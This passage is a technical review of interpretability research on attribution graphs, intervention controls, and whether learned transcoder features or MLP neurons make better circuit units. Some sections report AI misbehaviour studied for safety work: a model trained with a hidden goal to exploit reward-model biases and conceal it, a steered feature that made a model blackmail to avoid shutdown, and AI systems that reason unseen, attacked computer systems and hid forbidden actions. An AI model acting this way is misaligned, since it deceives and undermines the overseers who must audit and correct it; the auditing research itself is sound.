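Ameisen and colleagues write that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention patterns are frozen. The target feature measures the residual stream along a fixed direction, and the intervention changes the stream by a known amount, so the experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. If the patching range ends just before the target's layer, the result is guaranteed to agree with the edge.

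So if researchers ablate the sarcasm feature and see the politeness feature's preactivation rise by 6, they have learned little about the model. They learn more by checking whether the features after politeness, and then the output, change as predicted, because those effects pass through the model's own MLPs, which may not behave like the transcoder.

Freezing attention also hides inhibition that works by changing where the model attends, as in the earlier example with the word "kindly". Researchers can run the experiment once with attention frozen, to test the graph, and once with attention free, to measure the total effect. The difference between the two results is the part of the effect that depends on changes in attention.

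### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues measured the accuracy of their graphs on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph, using a patching range of three layers, and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between an ablated feature's influence score for a later feature and the size of the change in that later feature was 0.72. (A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relationship.) Influence scores were also better than direct edges or the features' activations at predicting how much each ablation changed the model's output.

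The result is weaker evidence about inhibition than about influence in general. The influence scores ignore the signs of edges, so the researchers compared them with the absolute size of each change. A graph with every inhibitory link wrongly marked as excitatory would have had the same correlation. The researchers also divided each change by the target's original activation, which is impossible when that activation is zero, so the test leaves out features that inhibition had turned off completely.

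In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, and compared the effects on the residual stream. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These numbers fit together: if two vectors $u$ and $v$ both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, then

$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4.$$

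At that point, the replacement model gets the size of the effect about right, but its direction is off by about 37 degrees.

The errors compound over further layers. The direction gradually becomes less accurate, while the size can become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes this. The original model divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's length, which limits how much a change that lengthens the stream affects later layers. The replacement model keeps that number fixed.

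Per-layer transcoders had similar errors in direction. They were slightly more accurate one layer after the change, but their errors then grew somewhat faster.

These results justify more confidence in short paths than in long ones. A claim that a sarcasm feature in layer 7 affects a feature in layer 9 is safer than a claim about how that sarcasm feature affects the output twenty layers later. The successful experiments in published case studies are consistent with this, because they usually change whole groups of features and check only whether the effects go in the expected direction.

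### Removing an answer is easier than producing a new one

Many intervention experiments suppress a group of features and check whether the model's answer disappears. This is weak evidence, because suppressing random features often has the same result. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), a revised version of the probe-prompting study, gives the details.

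Their method labels features automatically. It checks each feature on four or five short prompts about the concepts involved, such as Dallas, Texas and state capitals, and groups features by the words on which they are most active. To test the groups, the researchers tried to replace one answer with another in Gemma 2 2B. For example, the model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To change this to "Sacramento", they suppressed features from the Dallas graph and amplified features from the graph of a similar prompt about Oakland.

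They repeated each swap using random features from outside all the relevant groups, with the same number in each layer as the labelled features. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let the model recalculate its attention.

| Subject | Original answer removed, labelled features | Original answer removed, random features | New answer produced, labelled features | New answer produced, random features |
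|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Founders of companies | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0% |

In three of the four subjects, the random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled ones did. A researcher who checked only whether the answer disappeared would have concluded that the random features were the better circuit.

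Birardi and Paulo explain that almost any large disturbance can remove an answer, but producing a particular answer requires features that represent it. The disturbance in these swaps was very large because the researchers added 20 times the normal contribution of every amplified feature. This amplification probably caused some of the lost answers, so the table does not show that gently ablating random features would remove as many.

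The labelled features did much better when the researchers chose the best combination of groups and the best strength for each swap, producing the new answer in 72.8% of swaps for state capitals, 77.8% for books, 41.7% for companies and 18.9% for painters. Choosing the best of many attempts inflates any success rate, so the researchers also tuned the random interventions, which succeeded at most 7.6% of the time. The comparison still slightly favours the labelled features, which had seven combinations to choose from, while the random condition had three sets. The published success rates for random features on state capitals are inconsistent, ranging from 0.2% to 4.6%, but all are far below the rate for labelled features.

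Another control ignored the labels and selected features with the highest influence scores until their combined influence matched that of the labelled groups. Swapping these features produced the new answer in only 1.1% to 7.1% of swaps, so influence alone does not reliably show which answer a feature supports.

Stronger steering did not help. The most successful strengths clustered around 2.4 and 6.9 times the features' normal contribution, well below the default of 20. When the researchers tried strengths of 50, 100 and 200 on 80 swaps that had nearly worked, none succeeded. Changing more groups of features could also lower the success rate. For books, changing the features for both the book and the author produced the new answer in 66.7% of swaps, but also changing the features for the character named in the prompt reduced this to 5.6%.

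### Controls for a claim of inhibition

The difference between removing and producing an answer also matters when testing inhibition. If researchers add a sarcasm feature to a polite prompt and the politeness feature becomes less active, sarcasm may be inhibiting politeness, but a general disturbance could have the same effect. If they remove the sarcasm feature from a sarcastic prompt and the politeness feature becomes active, a disturbance is a less likely explanation, because the change has activated a specific feature. Researchers should test both directions and give more weight to the second result.

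When researchers compare the result with the effect of changing random features, the two interventions should match in the number of features, their layers, and how much they change the residual stream. Matching only the number and layer isn't enough if the random features are much weaker.

Researchers can also check, as described earlier, whether politeness's preactivation rises by 1.5 for each unit they lower sarcasm. However, if they freeze attention and patch every layer up to politeness, a direct edge produces this linear rise automatically. The check is more informative if they let attention and the intermediate layers respond, or if they measure features that come after politeness.

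The changes should also keep each feature's activation within the range it reaches on ordinary text, which the earlier experiments on "can't answer" features did not do.

Even a well-designed experiment can miss a real link if other parts of the model compensate. Ameisen and colleagues note that previously inactive features may become active after an ablation and reduce its effect. Suppose sarcasm also suppresses a feature for hostility, which inhibits politeness. Ablating sarcasm removes its −6 from politeness, but the hostility feature then becomes active and contributes −5. Politeness's preactivation rises by only 1, even though the direct link is as strong as before.

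Researchers can detect compensation by rerunning the experiment with all other features held at their original values. If the effect on politeness rises from 1 to 6, other features had been compensating. Both numbers are useful, since the 6 measures the link itself and the 1 measures how much it matters when other features can respond.

### Planned words in open models

Hanna and Ameisen used several of these controls when they studied how Qwen-3 models choose "an" before a planned word such as "accountant". They looked for planning features, which were active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or were strongly active on texts containing it.

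Ablating a model's planning features when it had answered correctly made it worse at choosing "an". Multiplying those features by 5 when it had answered incorrectly made it much better at choosing "an". Neither intervention had much effect when the correct word was "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default, since the models then need information about the planned word only to override it. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a".

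The random-feature control showed an asymmetry similar to that of the answer swaps. Ablating random features sometimes made the models perform worse, but amplifying them did not improve performance. The improvement from amplifying planning features is therefore stronger evidence than the damage from ablating them.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly by changing the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, and amplifying the planning features harmed performance as often as it helped. The planning features therefore seem to work largely through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an".

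The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often chose the wrong word. Amplifying their planning features corrected many of these mistakes, so the models apparently had much of the necessary circuit but did not activate it strongly enough. Far fewer planning features were active when these models failed on "an" than when they succeeded.

Poetry requires planning over a longer distance. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it" and found that a "rabbit" feature shaped the whole next line so that it could end with that word. Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar planning in Qwen-3, using 985 opening lines. At the end of each line, they suppressed features for its rhyming sound and amplified features for a different one.

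The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. This is a stronger result than it first appears, because the largest model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without any intervention. Changing the features affected the final word, but there was little evidence that the model had planned the rest of the line around it. When the researchers removed the last word and steered the model again, it was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the altered line than after the original one.

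Open models also let researchers test new methods on behaviours they already understand. GPT-2 Small, for instance, completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with numbers above 32. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this to attention heads that carry the starting year to the end of the sentence, and to later MLPs that promote larger numbers. Dunefsky and colleagues later examined one of those MLPs with a transcoder and found features that respond to particular ranges of starting years and promote later ones. The agreement is reassuring because the transcoder was trained on general text, with no information about the known circuit.

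### Whether a circuit describes a task

An intervention on one prompt cannot show whether the same circuit operates on other prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, identifying which of two people receives something, finding an object's colour in a passage, easy science questions, and difficult science questions.

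For each task, they scored every unit's contribution to the correct answer on each of 1,000 examples. The top 10% of units formed the circuit for that example, and the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the circuit for the task. They then ablated the task's circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

They looked at two properties. A circuit is consistent if most of the same units recur from one example to the next. It is specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating the circuits of other tasks would. They measured specificity for task $A$ as

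$$G_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B,$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. For instance, if ablating the addition circuit costs addition 90 percentage points and ablating the other circuits costs it 30 on average, the gap is 60.

Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs were consistent across examples of a task but not specific to that task. With the main scoring method, a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit also belonged to the task's circuit. For most tasks, ablating these components did far more damage than ablating random components of the same types. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own, with an average specificity gap of only 0.7 percentage points. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs.

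A necessity test alone would not have revealed this problem. The components in the "addition circuit" are necessary for addition, but most of them are also necessary for science questions. The components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit were more specific to addition. Ablating them removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, using about 16,000 features for each of the model's 26 layers. They kept the SAE's errors fixed when they ablated features. The table compares these circuits with circuits of components and of individual neurons in the same model.

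| Unit | Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Specificity gap (% of original accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2 |
| SAE features | 17.3% on average | 28.3 |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7 |

Feature circuits were specific to their tasks but not consistent across examples. Ablating the addition features removed all of the model's accuracy on addition. For the colour task and the science questions, ablating a task's own features removed 55% to 72% of the original accuracy, while ablating another task's features removed 26% to 31%. But most of the features that mattered on one example did not matter on most others.

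In the task about two people, for example, ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. But ablating each example's own most important features lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. A drop of 12 nats makes the name more than 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while different features select the name in each example.

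Consistency may be somewhat higher than these numbers. Models often have several features for nearly the same concept, so two examples could use the same mechanism through different features. Grouping similar features might reveal this, but the researchers did not test groups. They did test larger SAEs, with about 65,000 features per layer, on three tasks, and consistency stayed the same on two and fell slightly on addition. The percentages for features and components are also not strictly comparable, because the researchers ranked only the features whose activation changed when they altered the prompt.

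The makeup of a component circuit depended more on the scoring method than on the task. Two standard methods produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means no components in common. Circuits that the main method found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Replacing components with their average activity instead of zero, however, made little difference to the main findings.

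Researchers who study sarcasm and politeness should therefore repeat the experiment on many sarcastic replies, and expect different sarcasm features to be involved.

### Removing a bias from a classifier

Researchers can use circuits to change a model's behaviour as well as to explain it. Marks and colleagues developed SHIFT, a method in which a person examines the features in a classifier's circuit and ablates those that should be irrelevant to its task.

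They tested it on a classifier that used Pythia-70M's activity to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced set of biographies, it identified the profession correctly only 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

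The researchers then ablated the features that seemed to concern gender rather than profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. After they retrained the classifier with those features still ablated, accuracy reached 93.1%, compared with 93.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

SHIFT's main advantage over ordinary retraining is that it did not need any examples of male nurses or female professors. It also provides better evidence than an experiment that only removes a behaviour, since random damage to a classifier is unlikely to make it more accurate. The method depends on a person recognising the unwanted features, which is fairly easy when they respond to words such as "she" but would be harder if a bias worked through features with vague or misleading labels.

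### A model trained with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues applied circuit tracing to a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had a hidden goal. Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others had developed this kind of model to test methods of auditing AI systems. During training, the model learned about supposed biases in reward models, which score an AI's responses during training. One such bias was favouring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training led the model to exploit such biases and to avoid revealing that it was doing so.

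The attribution graphs included features that represented the biases of reward models. These features were active at the start of the assistant's reply, even in conversations unrelated to reward models. They excited features for particular biased behaviours, which then affected the response. This suggests that training had made the goal part of how the model represented its role as an assistant.

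Inhibiting the reward-model-bias features reduced the rate of one of these behaviours from about 48% to 12%. The features therefore seem to contribute to the behaviour, although the remaining 12% suggests that the researchers did not suppress every path to it. As with the answer swaps, a general disturbance to the model could also have caused the drop. Comparing the result with the effect of inhibiting random features, and checking that the responses were otherwise unchanged, would make it more convincing.

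The experiment was also easier than a real audit would be, because the researchers knew what the model had been trained to do. They could therefore recognise that a feature for reward-model biases was important. An auditor who did not know the goal would have to pick out the same features from the many others active in every conversation.

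## Learned features or the model's own neurons

Researchers must choose a circuit's units before they can measure how those units affect each other. Most of the circuits described so far consist of learned features, which come from an auxiliary network. The main alternative is the model's own MLP neurons, which need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error as long as researchers keep all of them. Most researchers gave up on neurons because many of them respond to unrelated concepts, but several studies published in 2026 argue that abandoning them was a mistake.

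### The case for learned features

Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with the neurons of the same model. Since nearly all neurons are active to some degree, they set every neuron below a threshold to zero and repeated the comparison at many thresholds. A higher threshold leaves fewer neurons, which are easier to interpret but reproduce less of the MLP's output. At every threshold, transcoders offered a clearly better combination of sparsity, accuracy and interpretability, and cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones.

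This is good evidence that a few strong neurons are a poor substitute for a whole MLP, but weaker evidence about circuits, because researchers could trace influence through all the neurons and discard the unimportant ones afterwards. The transcoders also had an advantage because they were trained to reproduce the output with few units, while nothing compensated for the missing neurons. If the model's neurons can have negative activations, the rule as described would also have removed all of those, however strong. Ameisen and colleagues note that their method can give useful results with neurons.

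### Features that are too narrow or have gaps

Learned features also have defects. One is splitting, where a transcoder learns several narrow features instead of the general one that researchers want. The missing "say 'during'" feature is an example, because each feature that promoted the word was active on only some of the twelve prompts. Features also seemed to become less general as the transcoders grew. Researchers could use a smaller transcoder, but it would capture less of the model's computation. Some have proposed "Matryoshka" SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality at once.

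But some splits reflect real differences that a single feature would hide. In May 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on several similar-looking "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Amplifying one of the features made it resort to blackmail, but amplifying any of the others did not. That feature was linked to later features about acting on desperation, while the others were linked to features about discussing it.

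Absorption, the second defect, leaves gaps in general features. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that is inactive on New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. This can look like inhibition by the New York feature, but ablation can help distinguish the two. Features in the same layer have no edges to each other, so ablating the New York feature will not activate a general feature in the same layer. If a feature in an earlier layer is suppressing the general feature, ablating the earlier one should activate the general one.

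### One feature in place of a chain

Cross-layer transcoders can also merge several steps of a computation, as with the seven-step path of Copenhagen features described earlier.

Merging shortens paths, which helps because a trace stops at any step for which the transcoder lacks a feature. If each step had a 90% chance of being represented, a seven-step path would be complete only 48% of the time. But the merged feature may not match the model's own causal structure. If Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the model, as they did in the per-layer graph, suppressing the Denmark feature should weaken the later Copenhagen features. The merged graph cannot predict this, because it attributes the whole effect of the Copenhagen features to layer 1.

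### Circuits made of neurons

The first detailed challenge to learned features came from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by measuring the wrong numbers. Earlier studies had treated the individual numbers in the MLP's output as "neurons", instead of the activations that the MLP combines to produce that output. For example, if a neuron writes $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ to a four-number output, a circuit built from output numbers needs four nodes to represent an effect that takes only one node in a circuit built from neurons.

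Arora and colleagues tested both options in Llama 3.1 8B on the subject-verb agreement task described earlier. They found each circuit using 300 sentence pairs and tested it on 40 others, setting everything outside the circuit to its average value. Circuits of true neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output numbers. This may explain much of the earlier result in Gemma 2 2B, where 500 features had done as well as 50,000 "neurons".

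The remaining gap in size between neuron circuits and SAE circuits depended on how the researchers measured each unit's contribution. With integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at ten points, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, which freezes attention patterns and normalisation and makes the neurons' nonlinear function linear for the prompt being studied. Many current models calculate a neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers, and RelP halves each number's calculated contribution. If the numbers are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient gives 6 twice, a total of 12. Halving each result gives 3 and 3, which add up to the correct activation of 6.

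With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on this task almost completely. The comparison is reasonably fair, since the features and neurons came from the same model and went through the same tests, and the SAE circuits could even include error nodes. But it covers only one grammatical task and SAEs of one size, and it didn't include transcoders. Similar tests in two Gemma 2 models supported the result. The study of six tasks described earlier also supports it. Its neuron circuits were about as specific to their tasks as its SAE circuits, although they were less consistent across examples.

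A circuit with few nodes can still be hard to read. When Arora and colleagues selected the edges between neurons as well as the neurons themselves, they needed about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80% of the behaviour.

They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Automatic tracing found 257 important neurons, from which the researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", much like the groups of transcoder features Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Steering any group except the one for the general concept of a state changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

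The researchers could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions by varying the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron between zero and twice its original value. This would be hard to do if each neuron held an arbitrary mixture of concepts.

### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the boldest claim about neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay. Cammarata examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling them the neuron's two poles. In Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. By contrast, a 2023 project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

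Better tools and newer models account for part of the difference, but how a neuron's job is defined matters too. Cammarata describes a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would probably call the two responses unrelated. Cammarata counts all three as one job because each grew out of the one before, and argues that most apparent mixtures of jobs in neurons arise this way rather than from superposition.

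The estimate also depends on how many weak activations researchers include. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough guide and expects the share to change with the threshold, the layer and what counts as "one thing". The figure is best read as evidence that strong activations usually make sense.

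Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), from the same company, ran more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

To find out what a neuron does, they traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested whether these descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour:

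- A model given a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It could predict strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
- It could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, because random text rarely mentions Colorado or any other specific concept. The second is harder, because the description must capture the activity that the model depends on. The results of both tests support using neurons, but they do not show that transcoder features of the same model would do worse. Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic.

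*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons write as well as what activates them. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so it can respond to unrelated texts and still make the same contribution. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention John.

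In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it concerns what a neuron contributes on one occasion, not how many functions it has overall. The estimate also depends on the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words. The lens averages derivatives over many token positions, and Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions add a lot of noise. If the lens misses a second concept, the estimated rate will be too low.

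Their other results help explain why neurons can work in circuits. A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning if researchers move it to most other layers. Researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually less accurate at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

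### Replies to the claims about neurons

The published replies to Goodfire's studies mostly question how far the results apply to other models and texts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In each of four families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

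Both measures are valid, but the number matters more to someone trying to read a circuit. It is much larger than the average of 235 active features per token in Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder, but the two tests set different standards. The neurons had to keep the model's predictions almost unchanged, whereas error nodes supplied what the transcoder missed.

The group also found that Goodfire's figure of 92.2% depends on which neurons are counted. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied has one shared expert that processes every token, and they left that expert intact. They kept 7.8% of the neurons in the other active experts, or about 18% of all active neurons if the shared expert is included. If researchers rank all these neurons together, they need to keep 12%.

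The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mainly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will appear to specialise in law because they rarely receive other text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This result may not carry over to Goodfire's model, where inneratom-ai has not yet run the test, because the choice of expert in that model depends much less on what the token is.

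*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the concern that results depend on which texts researchers study. This matters because researchers want interpretability partly to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron might have one clear role in ordinary text and another in an adversarial prompt. Transcoders have a similar problem, as the refusal graph full of error nodes showed.

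### Transcoder features that copy neurons

The closest comparison so far suggests that learned features and neurons overlap. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They looked for "neuron features", which are transcoder features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. They usually required a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, although the best cut-off varied between transcoders.

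Neuron features made up a minority of each transcoder but were active more than ten times as often as other features. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they accounted for a share of all feature activations ranging from 57.9% in the 1B model to 82.8% in the 27B model. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron.

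Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoders with pruned neurons directly, keeping only the strongest neurons at each token.

| Measure | Better unit |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing the MLP's output | Transcoder features |
| Preserving the model's predictions, after a small correction | Neurons |
| Interpretability of the strongest activations | About equal |
| Interpretability of all activations | Transcoder features |
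| Detecting concepts in 113 classification tasks | Neurons match or exceed transcoder features |
| Detecting particular two-word phrases | Transcoder features |

The second row reverses part of the 2025 result. The pruned neurons were also worse than transcoders at preserving predictions until Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map to adjust the neurons' combined output. With the map, the neurons overtook the transcoders. The test probably favours neurons, because the map was trained partly on the measure used for the comparison, while standard transcoders learn only to reconstruct MLP outputs. The experiment on GPT-2 showed that transcoders also preserve predictions better after being trained to do so.

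The two rows on interpretability help reconcile the conflicting claims about neurons. Someone who looks only at a neuron's strongest activations will often see one concept, but sampling its whole range will reveal more concepts.

The last row is the best evidence that transcoders find something neurons lack. For 75.6% of the 1,500 two-word phrases tested, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself. Neurons almost never did this, though in a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which has many more neurons, they did so for 20.1% of phrases. When a prompt asked for the translation of the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activated three polysemantic neurons in one layer, and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented "red" more cleanly.

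It is less clear whether the model itself uses these additional features. When the researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, most features appeared in only one of the pair. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 appeared in both, and 78% of these were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 appeared in both, close to the 20,480 units in the layer if each neuron's positive and negative signs count separately. But only 48% of those were neuron features, so about half of the stable features in the largest transcoder need another explanation.

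The researchers also compared how small changes to the input affect the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder. The match was only about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Neuron features alone scored equally well, while the other features alone scored about 0.05. This test favours neuron features, because the MLP's response is the sum of its neurons' responses, so a feature that copies one neuron reproduces part of that sum. Even so, the test shows that the other features do little to help the transcoder match the MLP's response to small changes.

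The proportion of neuron features partly reflects how researchers train transcoders. With one training method, many of the other features stayed close to their random starting values. When the researchers instead started the encoder vectors at neuron directions, the share of features with at least moderate similarity to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, with little loss of accuracy.

Neuron features at least let researchers check one kind of circuit against the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, earlier research had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching transcoder features, and ablating their contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. A link deserves more confidence if it appears in both a transcoder graph and a neuron graph. This check may work less well for cross-layer transcoders, because in two open ones, features that wrote more to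 later layers resembled neurons less.

### Neurons that can both excite and inhibit

The choice of units also changes the meaning of inhibition, because many neurons can have negative activations. In the Llama and Qwen models described here, the MLP measures the residual stream along two directions for each neuron. If the results are $g$, the gate, and $u$, the neuron's activation is

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

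SiLU is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $g$ is strongly negative. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron is active, and $u$ determines the sign of any strong activation. The neuron adds $a w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its output direction. When $a$ is negative, the neuron writes in the direction opposite to $w$.

Suppose a neuron has a weight of −1.5 to a politeness feature. When the neuron's activation is 4, the edge is −6 and the neuron inhibits politeness. The same weight gives an edge of +6 when the activation is −4, so the neuron then excites politeness. An ordinary transcoder feature cannot switch between inhibiting and exciting in this way because its activation is never negative. A transcoder would need two features with opposite decoder vectors, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons with matching features typically had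 two, one for each sign.

Negative activations are common. In the Dallas circuit, Arora and colleagues list 13 of the 23 selected neurons by their negative activations, including the "say a capital" neuron that could change most answers. The "John" neuron also contributes through negative activations, which promote the tokens that its direction $w$ suppresses. A researcher who looked up only the tokens that $w$ promotes would misread the neuron's effect.

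The sign also matters when researchers average over many prompts. If the neuron in the example is at 4 on half of the tokens and −4 on the other half, its average effect on politeness is zero, even though it raises or lowers politeness by 6 every time. Treating the neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units solves this problem, because each unit's effect on a given target always has the same sign. The same is true of a transcoder feature when it and its target are at the same token.

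A feature can also inhibit a gated neuron in two ways. For example, if a neuron that promotes courteous wording has $g = 3$ and $u = 2$, a sarcasm feature can inhibit it by lowering either $g$ or $u$.

| Effect of sarcasm | $g$ | $u$ | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| Lowers $u$ by 4 | 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| Lowers $g$ by 6 | −3 | 2 | −0.3 |

In the last row, sarcasm turns the neuron off. In the second row, it reverses the neuron's effect, making courteous wording less likely. In the worked example with ReLU-like features, more sarcasm had no effect once the politeness feature reached zero.

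Using neurons does not make suppressed units easier to find. In the last row, sarcasm has lowered the neuron's activation by 6.0. But RelP freezes the gate's nonlinearity at its current, almost closed value, so it would give the link a strength of only about −0.3. Both the neuron and the link would probably be left out of the graph. As with transcoders, researchers would need to compare the prompt with one on which the neuron is active, or recalculate the activation without the source.

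Negative steering also means something different for neurons than for transcoder features. A transcoder feature never reaches −4 in normal use, but a neuron may do so on ordinary text. Setting a neuron to −4 could introduce a second meaning, since its positive and negative activations often have different roles. Ablation is safer if the aim is only to remove the neuron's contribution.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

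While researchers debated which units to map, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had produced many of the best-known maps, changed its goals. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

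One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, researchers will learn less from reading a model's output and will need tools that inspect its internal activity.

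Another reason is that AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. People investigating these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of the context led to its decision. The team therefore now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not mention and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

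These reasons concern urgency and do not show whether features or neurons are the better units. A partial circuit can be enough to investigate one incident if it includes the links that mattered, but a wiring diagram of a whole model would need a far more complete set of units than either approach has produced.

Gurnee and colleagues' July 2026 study found that a model can report, control and flexibly reason with a relatively small set of its internal representations, while much more of its processing is automatic. Researchers can study such a set at a different level, without listing every feature or neuron involved.

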